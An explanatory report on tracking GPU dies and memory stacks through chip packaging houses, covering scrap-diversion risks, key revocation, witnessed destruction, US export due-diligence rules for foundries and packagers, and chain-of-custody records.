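The designer can check the first two rows without much help, because the foundry and SK hynix know how many parts they sent, and the finished packages can be counted on arrival. The last row relies on what the packaging house reports. The packaging house should be able to present 400 GPU dies and 1,600 stacks, broken or not, or prove what happened to them. Defective parts would add to these numbers.

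A dishonest company could obtain surplus parts most easily by reporting working packages as scrap. If it scrapped 200 packages but reported 250, it would have 50 complete accelerators that nobody was looking for.

Yield statistics alone are unlikely to expose a company that falsely records good dies as failures, because failure rates vary. If the rate were a constant 2%, a run of 10,000 dies would produce about 200 failures, give or take about 14 by chance, so 250 would look suspicious. But a new batch of resin or a badly adjusted machine could easily raise the rate to 2.5%, which would give the company a believable excuse.

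The test equipment can provide an independent count. In Tehranipoor's proposal, a security module at the factory communicates with every chiplet and with a remote server, so the designer can control testing from a distance and prevent overproduction. Tech Design Forum describes this as a defence against extra or relabelled parts. For an accelerator, the server could record the public key of every GPU die that powers up. If a package worked at final test and later appeared on the scrap list, the discrepancy would need to be explained. However, this check would miss a package that the packaging house reported as broken before it reached the tester.

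### Why surplus genuine dies are hard to find

A microscope or an attestation check can expose a false die because it must differ from the genuine one in some way. These checks can't detect a surplus genuine die, so the only evidence of one is a record that lists it at another location, or a missing record.

The best-known case of diverted AI dies shows how long diversion can go unnoticed. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the US Commerce Department, TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei. Huawei, which was under US export restrictions, obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI processors this way. The diversion became public in October 2024, when TechInsights found TSMC's silicon inside Huawei's products. The dies matched Sophgo's order, so inspecting them at the factory would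 not have revealed the diversion. The foundry's customer carried out this deception, not a packaging house, but dies diverted from a scrap bin would be just as hard to recognise.

One of the two main remedies is to revoke a scrapped die's key, which makes the die fail attestation anywhere in the world within minutes, even if nobody has found it. The other is to require the package manifest described earlier, which does the same for GPU dies that nobody reported missing. Neither stops a die from computing in a secret data centre, and neither affects the 1,600 memory stacks in the example, which have no keys.

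Destroying the scrap in front of a witness makes the parts unusable, so it prevents both reuse of the memory and use of the parts in a secret data centre. But the witness may not know which dies are being destroyed. A company could keep 40 working GPU dies and hand over 40 dead ones from somewhere else. If a die still powers up, the witness can send it a challenge and compare the key with the scrap list. A dead die can't respond, so the witness would have to open the package and look for the maker's marks, or send some of the dies to a laboratory. By the same sampling formula, if 40 of the 400 dies were substitutes, checking 29 at random would find at least one with about 95% probability.

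Both remedies are needed. Revocation should come first, on the day of the scrap report, because rejected packages may wait weeks for a witness.

### What US export rules ask of packaging houses

The US government has begun using packaging companies to detect diverted chips, but it hasn't given them a general duty to prevent tampering. The main rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, explained that a customer could order a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then pay a packaging contractor to build it into a product above the export limit. A foundry that didn't do the packaging might never find out.

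The rule therefore presumes, unless one of several exceptions applies, that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a restricted data-centre chip, and a foundry or packaging contractor needs a licence to export it. The bureau chose criteria that companies can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and together the foundry and packaging contractor can establish the transistor count. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had struggled to detect false claims by chip designers, so the bureau wanted direct visibility instead of relying only on attestations from designers and end users.

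이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets out the ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer.
2. The foundry verifies the chip itself.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and verifies that the finished product has fewer transistors than a limit, normally 30 billion.

Twenty-four companies are approved for the third route, six of them Korean. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung among them. A committee of government agencies decides which companies to approve.

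In effect, an approved company has to know how many dies are in a package and what is on them. If a customer split a 40-billion-transistor design into two dies of 20 billion each, only the packaging company would see them together. It could then expose a dishonest designer, but the rule relies on the packaging company's own honesty. The check also counts only transistors, so it would not detect a rejected GPU die substituted for a good one, because both have the same number.

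A package like the B200 also has far more than 30 billion transistors. NVIDIA would need to qualify through the first route, as an approved or authorised designer, and whether the chip could be exported wouldn't depend on the packaging company's count. The third route has mostly helped smaller designers who lack approval.

For more than a year, it was unclear whether the rule was fully in force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it had first appeared in another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce that regulation. In its August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China said that, as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had still followed the due-diligence rule, but it warned that a foundry could take the announcement as an excuse to stop.

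The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, keeps the presumption in amended form and narrows the exceptions. The second and third routes are no longer available if the designer or its ultimate parent company is based in certain countries, which according to 이 include China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and dividing a design into dies that each stay below the limit. The packaging company's verification no longer counts for those designers, who must be approved or authorised by the government.

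The details could still change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives chip designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days. Authorised designers also bring extra work, including quarterly reports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

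Another rule comes closer to requiring inspection of the product. Since January 2026, exporters seeking to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China under a special licensing policy have had to arrange independent testing in the United States to verify the chips' performance. Because the tester doesn't work for the buyer, this would be a good way to catch a package with faster memory than its description allows, but it would not catch a hidden die that left performance unchanged.

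### Custody records and who checks them

Export rules govern where a chip goes, so a designer who wants to know what happened inside the packaging plant has to require custody records in the contract. A useful record identifies each die or tray, when it changed hands, and who counted it on each side.

Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, proposes that companies verify each of these transfers cryptographically. The record would show who owns a chiplet at each stage and who may load keys or firmware into it, and the chiplet would leave the foundry locked. Samuel writes for Cadence, which sells the security circuits this requires. The proposal is sound for keys and firmware, and would stop a packaging house from loading its own credentials into a genuine die.

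Cryptographic evidence is weaker for the physical handover. A loose die in a tray has no power and can't produce a signature, so the people exchanging the tray would have to rely on its label and a count. Cryptography could confirm the die's identity only when it next powered up, probably after bonding, and a passive bridge never powers up. For these parts, a sealed tray, a camera and two people counting may provide better evidence than a digital signature.

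Standards in this area are immature. In 2022, Vashistha and colleagues wrote that there was no universal standard or independent body for validating the trustworthiness of chiplets. SEMI's ledger standard, described earlier, would help connect one company's records to another's. Samuel says that the groups behind UCIe and the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, are adding security to their chiplet frameworks. A common format makes records easier to compare, but someone still has to count the dies at the plant.

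The export bureau approves packaging companies, but its stated concern is misrepresented and diverted chips, and its approval does not certify that a plant handles scrap properly. The most natural auditor is the designer, who pays for the packaging and loses money if dies disappear. The designer's audits wouldn't be enough for an agreement between rival governments, since one side might suspect the designer too. An inspector acceptable to both would need access to the shipping records of the foundry, SK hynix and the packaging house, and the right to arrive unannounced and open sealed scrap bins.

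A die count is useful when it can be compared with a separate company's records. A contractor that steals 100 GPU dies must explain why its count differs from the foundry's. When TSMC both makes and packages the dies, it records both counts, so their agreement proves little. In that case, the designer should collect the wafer-test results for each die directly from the test equipment, so that it has its own list of good dies before packaging begins.
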